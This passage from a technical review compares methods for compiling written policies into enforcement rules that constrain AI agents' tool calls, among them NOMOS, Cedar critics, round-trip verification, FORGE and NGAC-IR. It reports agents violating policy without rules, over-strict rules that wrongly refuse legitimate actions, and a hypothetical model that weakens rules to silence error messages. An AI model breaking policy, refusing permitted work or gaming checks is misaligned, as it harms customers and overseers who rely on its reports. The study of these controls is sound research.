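The airline domain has no authentication tools, so the same kind of rule cannot be repaired there and must be removed. Yu and colleagues also compiled the airline policy with a frontier model, which produced a rule of this kind that guarded all 14 airline tools and would have refused every call. NOMOS repeats most of its checks whenever it loads a rule file, and this second run removed the rule. Six of the frontier model's 91 proposals also read a value that their tool lacked, so the checks were still needed with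 a more capable model.

The table shows the structural defects among the smaller model's proposals.

| Defect | Airline (79 proposals) | Retail (53 proposals) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards the tool that would clear its condition | 0 | 4 | Repaired |
| Demands confirmation for tools that only read data | 5 | 0 | Repaired |
| Reads a value that the tool lacks | 8 | 1 | Airline: rejected; retail: repaired |
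| Has a condition that no tool in the domain can clear | 5 | 0 | Rejected |
| Covers "all tools" without justification | 11 | 2 | Rejected |
| Total | 29 (37%) | 7 (13%) | |

Every tool the model named was real. Its faulty rules combined these tools with real conditions in ways that could not work or that applied too broadly. One rule would have made an agent ask for the customer's approval before looking up a flight's status.

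These counts overstate the number of distinct mistakes because the model read each policy five times, so one recurring error can appear up to five times. After the checks, the vote removed three airline proposals and one retail proposal, and merging duplicates left ten airline rules and five retail rules.

### What happened without the checks

Yu and colleagues then drew a fresh pool of 69 airline and 46 retail proposals, froze it, and switched checks off. With every check on, NOMOS produced eight airline rules and four retail rules, all of which could function. With every check off, it produced 14 airline rules, eight of which could not function, and five retail rules, three of which could not function.

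Switching off one check at a time showed which checks kept broken rules out. Removing the test for missing values let three broken airline rules through, and removing the test for conditions that no tool can clear let one through. In retail, removing the self-blocking test brought back the authentication deadlock. Removing the vote, the limit on "all tools" or the test for incompatible states did not change how many rules could function, but it did change which rules appeared or which tools they guarded.

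The researchers graded each finished rule on whether it could ever work, and their definition of a broken rule closely matches three of the checks. Finding zero broken rules with those checks on is therefore almost guaranteed. The result without the checks is more informative, since more than half of the rules in each domain were useless or worse.

The checks look for deadlocks one rule at a time, a limit that Yu and colleagues acknowledge, so two rules can each pass and still block each other. Suppose a refund agent must open a case before it may call `find_booking`, and must find the booking before it may open a case. Neither rule blocks the tool needed to satisfy its own condition, so both pass, but the agent can take neither step. The researchers built a pair of this kind from their own list of conditions, and NOMOS loaded it without flagging the deadlock.

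Checking all the rules together could find a pair that deadlocks only in combination. The check would start with a list of the tools that no rule blocks, add every tool whose conditions can be met by the user or by tools already on the list, and repeat until there was nothing left to add. Any tool left off the list is unreachable. NOMOS doesn't do this, so a clean result means only that no rule deadlocks by itself.

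### Replaying old conversations

A rule can be well formed and still do the opposite of what the policy requires. In a telecom domain that Yu and colleagues used during development, the policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler produced a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. The rule passed every static check because its condition and tool existed and its values matched.

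The researchers found the fault in the payment rule by replaying recorded conversations in which an agent had worked without any rules. They kept only the conversations that the benchmark had scored as successful and counted how many of the agent's calls each rule would have refused. The payment rule would have refused 47 of 49. The same condition guarded the tool that reactivates a phone line, where it was correct and would have refused none of 44 calls. Deleting the whole rule would have removed that useful restriction, so the repair has to target the combination of rule and tool.

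Replay takes little work because the recordings already exist and the rules are deterministic, but it is coarse. NOMOS flags a combination when it refuses at least 90% of the calls. The researchers chose 90% rather than 100% because the one known defect refused 47 of 49 calls. No combination in the airline or retail domains reached the threshold, although the rules would have refused five of the six bookings in successful airline runs. Most of those refusals came from requiring a fresh confirmation for every change. One confirmation rule guarded a tool that the agent never used in a successful run, so replay provided no evidence about that rule.

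### Fewer violations, and some wrong refusals

For the live test, an agent ran 50 airline tasks five times each and 114 retail tasks four times each, with and without the compiled rules. Yu and colleagues scored the results against separate reference rules they wrote by hand, 16 for airline and 11 for retail, because using the enforced rules would have been circular. They counted how many of the agent's data-changing calls broke a reference rule.

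| Measure | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Airline calls that broke a reference rule | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) |
| Retail calls that broke a reference rule | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |
| Airline, if one confirmation may cover several changes | 36.8% | 2.6% |
| Retail, if one confirmation may cover several changes | 13.6% | 5.3% |
| Airline tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% |
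| Retail tasks completed | 52.4% | 50.2% |

The fall is large under either reading of the confirmation rule. Part of the airline result is due to the agent acting much less, because NOMOS refused 226 of its attempted actions, but the agent didn't complete fewer tasks. Single-attempt completion did not change by a statistically significant amount in either domain. The chance of completing an airline task three times out of three rose from 23% to 37%, a statistically significant increase.

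The rates measure compliance with the reference rules, which leave out part of the policy. When the researchers had another model review a sample of calls, they found that the retail reference rules missed two kinds of violation, such as a refund to the wrong card. They added two rules to cover them, and the measured violation rate under NOMOS rose from 3.3% to 6.9%, although the agent's behaviour had not changed. NOMOS had no rule for either of the policy clauses involved, which account for 21 of the 40 remaining retail violations.

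The basic economy rule caused some false refusals. It blocks every use of the flight-changing tool on a basic economy reservation, but another clause lets those passengers change cabin as long as they keep their flights, and the same tool handles both kinds of change. In successful replayed runs, the rule refused 15 calls, all attempts to change only the cabin. Yu and colleagues confirmed four as false refusals. The reviewing model classified the other 11 as calls that should not have gone ahead, but for reasons that NOMOS does not encode, such as how the agent had presented the price.

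Comparing the compiled rules with the reference rules couldn't reveal this error, because the hand-written reference rule for basic economy has the same fault. All 228 airline calls that the compiled rules refused on replay also violated the reference rules, so precision appears perfect, but this is partly because both sets of rules share the mistake. Ten of the 234 airline violations in the table are cabin changes that broke no other reference rule. Without them the starting rate would be 63.5%, so the error hardly affects the main result, but it would wrongly stop some passengers from moving to a better seat.

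Whether other refusals were legitimate depends on how one reads the policy. The reviewing model would have allowed 48 more calls that NOMOS refused on replay, in each case because the model treated one "yes" as approval for several announced changes.

### What solvers and policy analysers add

NOMOS treats each condition only as a name. It records that a condition reads the reservation number, but not that "more than 24 hours" and "less than 12 hours" exclude each other. A solver or a policy-language analyser uses the content of the conditions and can search all possible values at once.

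Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, use Cedar's analyser to check generated rules. Gemini 3 Pro writes Cedar rules from an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents. A "hard critic" then checks the rules for syntax errors, schema mismatches, conflicts and rules that can never apply. If it finds an error, Gemini receives the error message and tries again, up to three times. A "soft critic" uses two further model calls to assess whether the rules match the meaning of the source text.

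Mondl and colleagues tested their Cedar rules on recorded runs from MedAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that work with electronic medical records. Hong and colleagues wrote the policy for an earlier study as 88 prose rules and coded 23 of them by hand. They counted no violations of those 23 rules in 300 ordinary runs, but the Cedar rules blocked 167 of those runs. Mondl and colleagues take this as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy.

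The figures could also mean that the Cedar rules block nearly all writing. Of the 86 runs in that group that tried to write to a record, the rules blocked 85; a single rule against all writing would have blocked all 86. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, required the agent to restate the patient's identity and the user to confirm before any write. The study measured coverage, but not whether an agent could still do its work under these rules. According to its discussion, overly strict policies can lead developers to switch the protection off.

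A code comment in the published rules also records an error in meaning. The policy allows the agent to mark a request as urgent if the user asked for that, but an earlier rule blocked urgent requests even when the user had asked. A rule like that is valid Cedar, can apply to some requests and need not conflict with any other rule, so an analyser would have nothing to flag.

The analyser also can't check whether a variable's value is accurate. For example, separate code decides whether the user has confirmed an allergy check by matching patterns such as "allergy", "checked" or "none" in the user's messages, and records the result as true or false. Cedar's reasoning can be correct even when that result is wrong.

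Other systems use still heavier tools. According to Yu and colleagues, VeriGuard writes policy functions in Python and proves that they meet formal contracts, while a system by Winston, Winston and Just passes each proposed tool call to a solver. Palumbo and colleagues can analyse their Datalog rules for contradictions, redundancy and unreachable rules. These checks can establish more than NOMOS can about how rules interact. But Yu and colleagues found no published counts of the defects that such tools catch in rules extracted by a model, so it is hard to tell how much these tools help in practice.

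A solver adds most when somebody supplies a formal statement of what the rules should do. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, give the example of a company whose finance managers can issue payments in business hours only. Invoices need approval first, except for requests from the corporate network. The intended condition is

`business_hours and (invoice_approved or corporate_network)`

A natural mistake is to write the exception as a rule of its own. The two rules together then allow

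`(business_hours and invoice_approved) or corporate_network`

Now a manager in the office can issue payments at midnight. Both rules are valid, each can apply, and they don't contradict each other because they only grant permission.

Zhou and colleagues catch the mistake by comparing the rules with reference policies. A ceiling check tests whether the rules allow anything beyond an outer limit, and a floor check tests whether they allow everything they must. A liveness check tests whether at least one legitimate request gets through, so it would catch a rule set that forbids all writing. In the payment example, the ceiling check fails, and the solver can return a request such as the midnight payment as proof.

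Strong models can produce valid rules almost every time but correct ones much less often. On 375 test requirements, GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar for 97.9% but passed every check for only 33.6%. Claude Opus 5 reached 100% and 30.7%. The models had one attempt at each requirement, without feedback, and the requirements had deliberately intricate conditions, so these results don't predict the error rate on an ordinary policy.

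The reference policies are the weak point for an organisation that wants to copy the method. Zhou and colleagues started with structured specifications, had a model turn them into prose, and used an automated tool to build the checks. An organisation starts with the prose, so its ceilings and floors would themselves be formalizations of that prose, and nobody can prove them faithful to it.

Some static checks compare the compiled rules with the policy text. The pipeline in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) searches the policy for phrases such as "their own records" and tests whether the generated rule contains a matching ownership condition. Ordinary code does the comparison, so it does not depend on a model interpreting the text correctly. The check works only for phrases its developers thought to include.

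### What a clean static report entitles a reader to believe

If the rules pass a validator, the engine should be able to load and evaluate them. If they also pass checks like those in NOMOS, no single rule has any of the listed defects. If a solver has also compared every pair of rules with opposite outcomes and found no conflicts, no case that the schema can describe will receive two opposite answers. These results apply only to the version checked, so a later edit requires another run.

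A clean report says very little about faithfulness, and pursuing one can even make the rules worse. The three refund rules fail the pairwise contradiction check. Reversing the denied-boarding rule to

`denied_boarding → not refund`

removes the conflict. So does deleting it. Either change produces a clean report and deprives the passenger of the refund that the policy promises her. A model that keeps revising rules until the error messages stop could make either change, unless something outside the rules holds it to the text.

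When NOMOS rejects a faulty proposal, the clause behind it may end up with no rule, and the remaining rules look better because the faulty one is gone. Its extraction pass also produced proposals from only six of the eight sections of the airline policy and eight of the 12 in the retail policy. To judge coverage, a reader needs both the compilation report, which lists the rejections, and the policy itself.

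## Translating the rules back into plain language

A formal rule and its policy sentence are in different languages, so comparing them takes someone who can read both. Most static checks examine only the rules and skip this comparison. Back-translation makes it easier. A model turns the rule into ordinary language, and a person or another model compares the result with the original sentence.

Suppose a model translates the deadline rule `hours_to_request > 24 → not refund` as "No refund if the request comes more than 24 hours after booking". A reviewer who has never seen a formal language can tell that this matches the first sentence of the refund policy. But prose is vaguer than a rule. If the rule had `≥` in place of `>`, the model might write "Passengers must request refunds within 24 hours of booking". That is very close to the policy's wording, and the reviewer would not learn that the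 rule now denies a refund requested at exactly 24 hours.

In a round trip, a model turns the back-translation into a formal rule again, and a solver compares this rule with the first one. The comparison would detect a `≥` that had become a `>`, but it does not include the policy text.

### Three translations and a solver

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tested a round trip at Stanford on Texas statutes. It needs no reference solution, which matters for statutes because experts would take a long time to formalize hundreds of provisions by hand. Each provision goes through four steps:

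1. A model formalizes the legal text. Call the result R₁.
2. The model turns R₁ into ordinary language without seeing the legal text.
3. The model formalizes that new text. Call the result R₂.
4. An SMT solver, Z3, looks for a case in which one of R₁ and R₂ is true and the other false.

If the two versions give the same result in every case, they are logically equivalent and the provision passes. Each translation is a separate call to the model, and the calls share only their instructions and the schema, which has close to 200 entries.

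When the solver finds a difference, a model receives all four texts (the provision, R₁, the back-translation and R₂) and identifies the first translation that went wrong. The model then redoes that translation, using the diagnosis as feedback and changing only what is necessary, as instructed. The pipeline reruns any later translations, and the solver compares R₁ and R₂ again. The pipeline allows three rounds of repair.

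### Agreement on a wrong rule, disagreement over a right one

Take the first refund sentence, "A refund must be requested within 24 hours of booking", and suppose the model misreads it as 24 hours of departure. With `hours_before_departure` for the time from the request to the flight, R₁ is

`hours_before_departure > 24 → not refund`

The back-translation accurately restates R₁, saying that passengers must request refunds within 24 hours of departure. The model then formalizes this sentence correctly, and R₂ is identical to R₁, so the solver finds no difference. Yet under these rules, a passenger who books a flight for next month and requests a refund ten minutes later will not get one, although she is well within the policy's deadline.

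Only the first translation was wrong, and the later two preserved its mistake because they were accurate. A reviewer who compared the back-translation with the policy would probably spot "departure" where the policy has "booking", so on this error the simpler design does better than the full round trip. In the full round trip, a model is shown the original sentence again only to diagnose a disagreement.

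The schema can cause this kind of error. If it has a variable for the departure time but none for the booking time, both formalizations may use the departure time instead. Amrollahi and colleagues give dropped conditions as another example of a mistake the check cannot detect. If the first formalization omits "on a flight that operated" from the second refund rule, the back-translation won't include it, and neither will the second formalization.

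Now suppose the model gets the rule right:

`hours_to_request > 24 → not refund`

But the back-translation says "Passengers who ask within 24 hours of booking get a refund". This turns a requirement for refunds into a promise of one, and R₂ becomes

`hours_to_request ≤ 24 → refund`

The solver reports that the two rules differ, because a passenger who asks after two hours and is refused satisfies the first rule but breaks the second. The check has therefore rejected a correct rule.

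Amrollahi and colleagues describe agreement as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. The departure rule shows why it isn't sufficient. Agreement is necessary for all three translations to be faithful, because if they all preserve meaning, R₁ and R₂ must be equivalent. A disagreement therefore proves that at least one translation changed the meaning. But the error may be in the second or third translation, and an organisation that enforces R₁ needs only the first to be right. Agreement is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for R₁ to be faithful, but it is evidence, and its strength depends on how often each kind of mistake occurs.

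A false alarm does more harm when it triggers a repair. If the diagnosis wrongly attributed the error to the first translation of the deadline sentence, the model could rewrite the correct rule as `hours_to_request ≤ 24 → refund`. The next back-translation and formalization would probably preserve that rule, so the solver would find the two versions equivalent and the pipeline would accept an unfaithful rule in place of a faithful one.

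### The Texas experiment

The researchers took 150 traffic rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 wildlife rules from the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code. They ran the pipeline separately with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, using one model for all three translations in each run. They also tried two simpler repair methods that didn't require a diagnosis. One redid a randomly chosen translation, and the other restarted the whole process from the legal text.

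The table gives the share of rules for which the solver found the two versions equivalent.

| Rules and translating model | No repair | Random stage redone | Whole trip redone | Diagnosed stage redone | Same, with Claude diagnosing for GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude | 44.7% | 66.7% | 64.7% | 85.3% | n/a |
| Traffic, GPT | 61.3% | 78.7% | 84.7% | 82.7% | 90.7% |
| Wildlife, Claude | 62.3% | 77.9% | 81.8% | 85.7% | n/a |
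| Wildlife, GPT | 67.1% | 77.6% | 85.5% | 78.9% | 94.7% |

The GPT wildlife figures cover 76 rules, because GPT produced no first formalization for one of them.

Every kind of repair helped, including random repair. Some of that gain comes from having more attempts, since each method stops as soon as the two versions agree. Targeted repair worked best when Claude did everything, and on the traffic rules it also took far fewer model calls, about 7 per repair compared with 20 for starting over. Its lead on the wildlife rules is less certain, because in two repeats of the experiment, targeted repair and starting over averaged the same number of equivalent rules.

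With GPT, starting over worked better than targeted repair on both statutes because of how GPT diagnosed the errors. It attributed the problem to the first translation in 83% of repair rounds on the traffic rules and 97% on the wildlife rules. Redoing the first translation means redoing the other two as well, so targeted repair usually amounted to starting over with an extra call for the diagnosis.

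Most of this habit came from the prompt, which instructed the model to examine the translations in order and stop at the first failure. When the researchers asked GPT to consider all three together, the share of first-round diagnoses that placed the failure in the first translation fell from 84% to 9% on traffic and from 96% to 16% on wildlife. Most of these diagnoses shifted to the third translation. Both sets of diagnoses covered the same failed trips, so at least one set must contain many mistakes.

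Letting Claude make the diagnoses while GPT still did all the translating and repairing produced the highest rates in the table. It also reduced the number of calls per repair on the wildlife rules from 26 to 6. Unreliable diagnosis was therefore what limited repair with GPT. Claude's diagnoses were still far from perfect. One of the researchers, without seeing the system's answers, marked the first faulty translation in 11 failed trips from the Claude runs and agreed with the system on seven.

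Three of the methods (random, starting over and targeted repair by the same model) all failed on 26 rules. The difficulties came from ordinary features of policies. For some rules, the schema lacked a word for something in the law, and the two formalizations used different substitutes. Others had nested "and" and "or" conditions, or a numerical limit that depended on another variable. Exceptions were also hard, because the back-translation tended to restate them as positive rules, which the next formalization then inverted.

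The pipeline treats each rule as self-contained, so it would not find the conflict between the no-travel and denied-boarding rules. Each rule could be translated into formal form and back into plain language without any change in meaning.

### Are the rules that pass more faithful?

Since agreement can be wrong, the researchers also compared the legal text with the back-translation using a much smaller model trained for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They tested whether each text followed from the other and sorted the pairs into six categories. They counted a rule as drifted if the model judged the two texts unrelated or contradictory.

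After targeted repair, with each model making its own diagnoses, rules that failed the solver's check drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as often as rules that passed, depending on the statute and the model. The gap also existed before any repair. Amrollahi and colleagues conclude that formal equivalence predicts faithfulness but does not guarantee it.

I would expect some relation of this kind, but the ratio is weaker evidence than it looks.

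The comparison and the solver's check both use the back-translation. If the back-translation garbles a correctly formalized rule, the rule is likely to fail the check and show drift.

The definition of drift also makes a gap between passing and failing rules more likely. The researchers chose the "unrelated" and "contradictory" categories partly because those two separated passing rules from failing ones. They had good reason to omit "strengthened", since back-translations tend to repeat the schema's wordy names and the small model mistakes the extra words for stricter conditions. But across all the repair methods, the model rated the two texts equivalent almost as often for failing rules (38%) as for passing ones (42%). It rated the back-translation weaker than the law for 10% of failing rules and 11% of passing ones.

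Counting each rule once per translating model, 258 of 453 passed before repair and 378 passed after targeted repair. The share of passing rules that drifted was 15.1% both times. This is reassuring, because the share should have risen if repair had mostly pushed bad rules through the check. Still, about one in seven passing rules had a back-translation that the small model judged unrelated to the law or in conflict with it.

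A person can judge a formalization directly, without a back-translation. One of the researchers, who has training in formal methods, compared 25 rules from the Claude runs with their formalizations without knowing the solver's verdicts. The researcher judged the formalization faithful for 13 of the 14 rules that had passed and 8 of the 11 that had failed. The other four each had one detail wrong, such as a limit or a qualifier, but none badly distorted the law.

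The difference is in the expected direction, but a split at least this favourable to the check would occur about one time in five even if the verdict had no bearing on faithfulness. The more useful finding is that discarding every rule that failed would have removed more correct rules than faulty ones in this sample. Amrollahi and colleagues treat the sample as a rough guide and advise against using even the passing rules in safety-critical systems without independent expert review.

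### Hiding the source from the back-translator

Palumbo and colleagues use back-translation without a second formalization. Their enforcement system, FORGE, was earlier called PCAS (Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems), the name used in *Before the Tool Call* (2026), a paper on authorising agents' actions. FORGE is guaranteed to block any agent action that its Datalog rules deny, as long as it intercepts every relevant action and records the facts correctly. The guarantee doesn't cover the translation from the policy into rules, which has its own checks.

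The translation pipeline starts by rewriting the policy as a numbered list of small requirements, each with a single condition. The two-way check of links between requirements and rules uses this list, so it would expose a missing denied-boarding rule, but not if the pipeline had left the policy's sentence on denied boarding out of the list.

A model next describes each rule in plain language. It sees the rule and the number of the requirement, but not the requirement's wording, and the pipeline compares the description with the requirement only afterwards. A model that saw the wording might describe what an ambiguous rule was supposed to mean. For example, if it saw the departure rule together with the sentence about booking, it could easily write "booking" instead of "departure".

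Hiding the policy text from the model that translates the rules doesn't remove every hint, because the rules contain variable names. A model given `denied_boarding` will write "denied boarding", however the software sets that variable. Its description will therefore match the policy even if the software also sets the variable for passengers who reach the gate late.

The comparison also misses errors in the numbered requirement itself. If the pipeline misread "booking" as "departure" while making the list, the requirement, the rule and the description would all contain the same error. The comparison can also miss exceptions in other clauses. For example, NOMOS's basic economy rule wrongly blocked cabin changes, but it would pass a comparison with its own source sentence.

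The pipeline uses recorded runs of the agent to check the rules' assumptions about the software, such as the fields in a tool's result or the label on a customer's messages. A rule that looks for the wrong label may never apply. A plain-English translation would not reveal this error because it would still make sense. But confirming that the labels are correct does not show whether the deadline runs from booking or departure.

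The last check compares the rules' decisions with those of a model acting as judge. The pipeline records the agent working without enforcement and notes every point where FORGE would have had to allow or deny an action. For each one, the judge receives the policy and the conversation up to that point, and decides whether the policy permits the action. The developer revises the rules until their decisions match the judge's at every recorded point, except where the judge turns out to be wrong.

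Because the judge reads the policy itself, it could catch an error in the numbered list. It could also catch the departure rule, if the recordings included a passenger who asked for a refund soon after booking and long before the flight. But Palumbo and colleagues use the same underlying model as translator and judge, and they acknowledge that the two won't disagree if both misread a condition in the same way. A different model as judge might not make the same mistake.

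### The cancellation rule that passed

The researchers ran the whole translation process five times on the airline policy from τ²-bench, using recordings from ten tasks. They then enforced each translated policy on three other tasks, with five attempts at each. The agent completed 14, 15, 15, 13 and 10 of the 15 attempts under the five translated policies, and all 15 under a policy the researchers had written by hand. Five translations from an earlier version of the process did slightly worse on average, and the agent completed all 15 attempts under only three of the ten translated policies.

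All ten had agreed with the judge on every recorded decision.

Seven of the eight failures in the main experiment came from one task, in which the rules blocked a legitimate cancellation. The airline policy offers several ways to qualify for cancellation. In simplified form, a passenger qualifies if

`business_class or booked_within_24h or cancelled_by_airline or (insured and covered_reason)`

The translated rules required every passenger to have a covered reason, such as illness or bad weather, although only passengers who rely on their insurance need one. Some also required the customer's latest message to confirm the cancellation, whereas the hand-written policy allows the customer to confirm earlier in the conversation.

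The code that checked for covered reasons added to the problem because it did not recognise the customer's reason as she phrased it in this task. The hand-written policy relied on similar code that failed on the same phrase, but the failure did no harm there because she could qualify in another way.

The recordings included three attempted cancellations, and the judge considered all three violations, one because the agent had not verified eligibility and two because it lacked confirmation. A rule that refused every cancellation would have matched the judge's verdicts just as well, so the judge missed the error.

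Palumbo and colleagues do not explain why the back-translation also missed the mistake. One possible reason is the division into small requirements. "Covered reason" does appear in the policy, so a rule about it has a plausible source, but the mistake is in how the alternatives are combined. The researchers also do not report how many errors each check caught. That would require a count of known mistakes, such as errors seeded on purpose.

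The benchmark mainly scores whether the final result is right and does not check every action against the full policy. In retail conversations without enforcement, agents looked up products before authenticating the customer in 17 runs, and 13 of those runs received full marks. A translated policy that was too lenient could therefore score well on the three airline tasks. The overly strict cancellation rule was easier to find because it stopped the agent from finishing. Testing that rule on one recorded cancellation that the policy allowed without a covered reason could have revealed the error before deployment.

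## An access-control pipeline measured at every stage

Habib and colleagues tested the checks in NGAC-IR, their form-filling pipeline for access rules, on two sets of known errors. They seeded one set in existing rules and found the other by marking the pipeline's real output sentence by sentence. They also measured what the grammar contributed and how the enforcement engine answered requests. In *TEXT2NGAC*, Habib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had already measured the stages of an earlier system on the same 714 policy sentences, which come from requirements documents for a health-record system, a university's course registration and a conference system.

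### One sentence on its way into the graph

In a Next Generation Access Control (NGAC) graph, which follows the NIST standard of that name, an assignment places one item inside another, such as a patient's medical identification number inside the patient record. An association permits an action, and a prohibition denies one and overrides any permission for it. An obligation pairs an event with a response the system must carry out. Permissions pass down the graph, so anyone who may read the patient record may also read everything inside it, including the patient's password.

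The course-registration document forbids students to register after registration closes. NGAC-IR would handle that sentence as follows:

1. The model fills in the form with a prohibition, the subject "student", the action "register", the target "course offering" and the condition "after registration closed".
2. The compiler draws a prohibition from "student" to "course offering" and stores the condition and the sentence's identifier with it.
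3. A structural check compares the prohibition with the permission to register, which comes from other sentences. Because their conditions differ, it issues a warning instead of an error.
4. A fixed template turns the rule into an English sentence, and a judge model decides whether the source sentence states it.
5. The export writes a deny statement for NIST's Policy Machine and keeps the condition as a comment.

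The Policy Machine ignores comments, and prohibitions override permissions, so it would refuse every student on every day of the year, even though every step worked as its designers intended. Habib and colleagues correctly point out that a conditional prohibition that always applies can only reduce access, but here it would stop all students from registering, which makes the registration system of little use.

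The earlier system, Text2NGAC, could not record a deadline. It stored an unconditional prohibition alongside two unconditional permissions, and its contradiction check reported a conflict. NGAC-IR can record the deadline, so the conflict becomes a warning, but the engine still cannot distinguish a request made before the deadline from one made after it.

### The grammar fixed the form only

The extraction model was Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model run on a single server with two consumer graphics cards. Habib and colleagues ran it with and without the grammar, using the same prompt and examples. Without the grammar, 32 of the 714 outputs did not compile. Of these, 26 had a part that was missing or of the wrong kind, such as an obligation without a response, and six had fields that the form does not have. The grammar raised the share of outputs that compiled from 95.5% to 100%.

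The share of outputs that exactly matched the reference rules rose only from 44.1% to 44.5%. That is about three more matches, although 32 more outputs compiled. The grammar is still useful because a sentence gets no rule if its output doesn't compile. But the compilation rate indicates almost nothing about whether the model interpreted the sentence correctly.

### How a check can find 99.7% of errors or 9.2%

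Text2NGAC checked its finished graph for five things: whether every sentence appeared in it, whether lines connected the right kinds of things, whether any rules conflicted, whether obligations were complete and whether anything was duplicated. To measure how well these checks caught errors, Habib and colleagues inserted 918 errors of eight kinds, such as a missing permission or one with its direction reversed. The checks found 915 of them, or 99.7%.

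In the first run, the checks found only 855 of the seeded errors. In two of the four graphs, they missed all 60 permissions that the researchers had added without a source sentence. Running the checks on normal output would not have revealed this gap. After the researchers required every permission and prohibition to name its source, the checks caught all 60.

The 99.7% figure is flattering because the researchers designed each kind of error to trigger a particular check. They acknowledged this and seeded four more kinds, modelled on mistakes the pipeline had made. The checks found between 97% and 99% of the errors of three kinds, but only 11 of 120 (9.2%) of the fourth, in which a permission names a broader resource than the sentence it came from. For example, if "patient record" replaces "medical identification number", the rule is still well formed, links to its sentence and conflicts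 with nothing. This is one of the more dangerous errors because it also gives access to the rest of the record.

The contradiction check found a real misreading. One sentence instructed health workers to enter a patient's identification number and then "enter or edit demographic information". The model applied "edit" to the number as well. The check caught this wrong permission only because another sentence prohibited anyone from editing the number.

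### A judge that reads the sentence

NGAC-IR adds a back-translation check. A fixed template translates each rule into English, so no model can introduce an error at this step. The judge, a separate call to Qwen3.8-27B, receives the English version, the source sentence and the two sentences before the source sentence. Habib and colleagues tested the check on the 120 over-broad permissions and on five other kinds of error.

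| What the researchers changed in the rule | Errors the judge found |
|---|---|
| Turned a permission into a prohibition, or the reverse | 120 of 120 |
| Replaced the response in an obligation | 50 of 50 |
| Named a different resource | 118 of 120 |
| Named a different actor | 114 of 120 |
| Named a broader resource | 109 of 120 |
| Named a different action | 104 of 120 |
| All six kinds | 615 of 650 (94.6%) |

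The judge found 109 of the 120 over-broad permissions, compared with 11 for the structural checks. It flagged 2.3% of the 610 unaltered permissions. It also flagged 15 of the 58 unaltered obligations, but several of these seem to have been wrong in the original graph. In one, the recipient of a message was the system, although the policy sentence named the authors. Some of the seeded errors that the judge missed were not clearly errors. For example, in a sentence about "notifications of acceptance and rejection", the alteration had replaced "notification" with "acceptance".

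Ordinary code can do slightly better than the judge at catching over-broad permissions. The Text2NGAC study includes a small program that flags a permission when its sentence names something inside the permitted resource. It found 114 of the 120 over-broad permissions and wrongly flagged 2.3% to 5.3% of correct ones, depending on the document. Writing such a check requires a developer to know which error to expect, while the judge also finds errors that have no check.

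The judge may not reach 94.6% on real mistakes, for two reasons. When the researchers inserted a wrong name, they chose one that shared no word with the original and did not appear in the sentence, whereas a model's own mistakes tend to stay closer to the text. The seeded set also contained no dropped conditions, so the result does not measure how well the judge finds them.

### Thirty-one real errors

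Habib and colleagues counted 683 of the 714 sentences (95.7%) as faithful on real output and found errors in the other 31. In 18 of the 31, the model had recorded a permission or duty only as an assignment, which gives nobody access. Seven obligations had the wrong trigger, four rules had lost a condition, one named the wrong object, and one came from an empty sentence.

An assignment contains no permission for the judge to assess, so the pipeline also has five simple checks that use no model. One flags sentences that contain "may" or "must" but produced only assignments, and another does the same for phrases such as "is presented with". Together, the judge and these checks sent 75 sentences (10.5% of the total) to a person. Those 75 included 26 of the 31 errors, 24 sentences with minor problems, and 25 correct sentences.

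The five errors the checks missed were all valid rules that stayed close to the wording of the source. Three had lost a condition, one named the wrong object, and one came from a list item whose permission appeared only in an earlier sentence. Overall, the checks caught all seven wrong triggers but only one of the four dropped conditions. The sample is small, but the weakness makes sense because the judge is told that a sentence may state several rules and that the rule being checked needs to be only one of them. It could therefore accept "students may register" as a rule stated by a sentence that lets students register until Friday. A system enforcing that rule could then approve registrations after the deadline.

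Qwen had served as both extractor and judge, so the researchers repeated the check with gpt-oss-20b, a model from another family. It flagged 73 sentences for review and found 24 of the errors. It caught only one of the five that Qwen had missed, so the two judges together still missed four. These errors seem hard for either model to detect, so using the same model for both roles is probably not the main reason Qwen missed them.

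### Faithful according to whom

The researchers marked the outputs themselves, with help from a language model and a written guide. They shuffled the outputs from all the systems, hid the systems' names, and gave identical outputs the same mark, which makes the comparison fairer. On the same sentences, Text2NGAC scored 90.2% and a version of the extractor without the form scored 89.5%. Blinding does less to support the 95.7% score itself, which comes from a single round of marking and depends on what the guide counts as correct.

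Under the guide, a sentence counts as faithful if its output has at most a "minor problem", such as a name that is too general. An over-broad permission could therefore count as an error in the seeding experiment but as a minor problem here. The researchers found minor problems in 133 sentences, and the checks flagged 24 of those. NGAC-IR's score is 77.0% if only outputs with no problem count as faithful. A hospital worried about false approvals would need to know how many of the 133 give somebody too much access.

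The guide and one of the simple checks are also based on the same interpretation of the text. Under the guide, a sentence in which a named person "is presented with" a list gives that person permission to view it, so an output with only an assignment is an error. The check flags exactly that combination and found ten of the 31 errors. Of the other 21, the pipeline's checks caught 16.

Text2NGAC looks far better than the newer NGAC-IR when scored by exact match with reference rules, but far worse when scored by faithfulness to the original sentences. In the earlier study, Habib and colleagues compared Text2NGAC's output with their own reference rules and counted seven errors in the 714 sentences. When they later checked the same output against the sentences themselves, they counted 70. NGAC-IR matched the reference rules for fewer than half of the sentences but was faithful to nearly all of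 them.

I find the faithfulness marks more informative than exact match, which penalises a rule for writing `appointment_details` where the annotator wrote `appointment_detail`. Annotators also do not always agree even on what type of rule a sentence states. But nobody outside the team has repeated the faithfulness marking.

### What 390 expected answers establish

Finally, to test enforcement, Habib and colleagues loaded the compiled policies into the Policy Machine, added a test user for each role and sent 390 access requests. Some requests had a direct or inherited permission, some were prohibited, and some had no permission. The Policy Machine returned the expected decision for every request.

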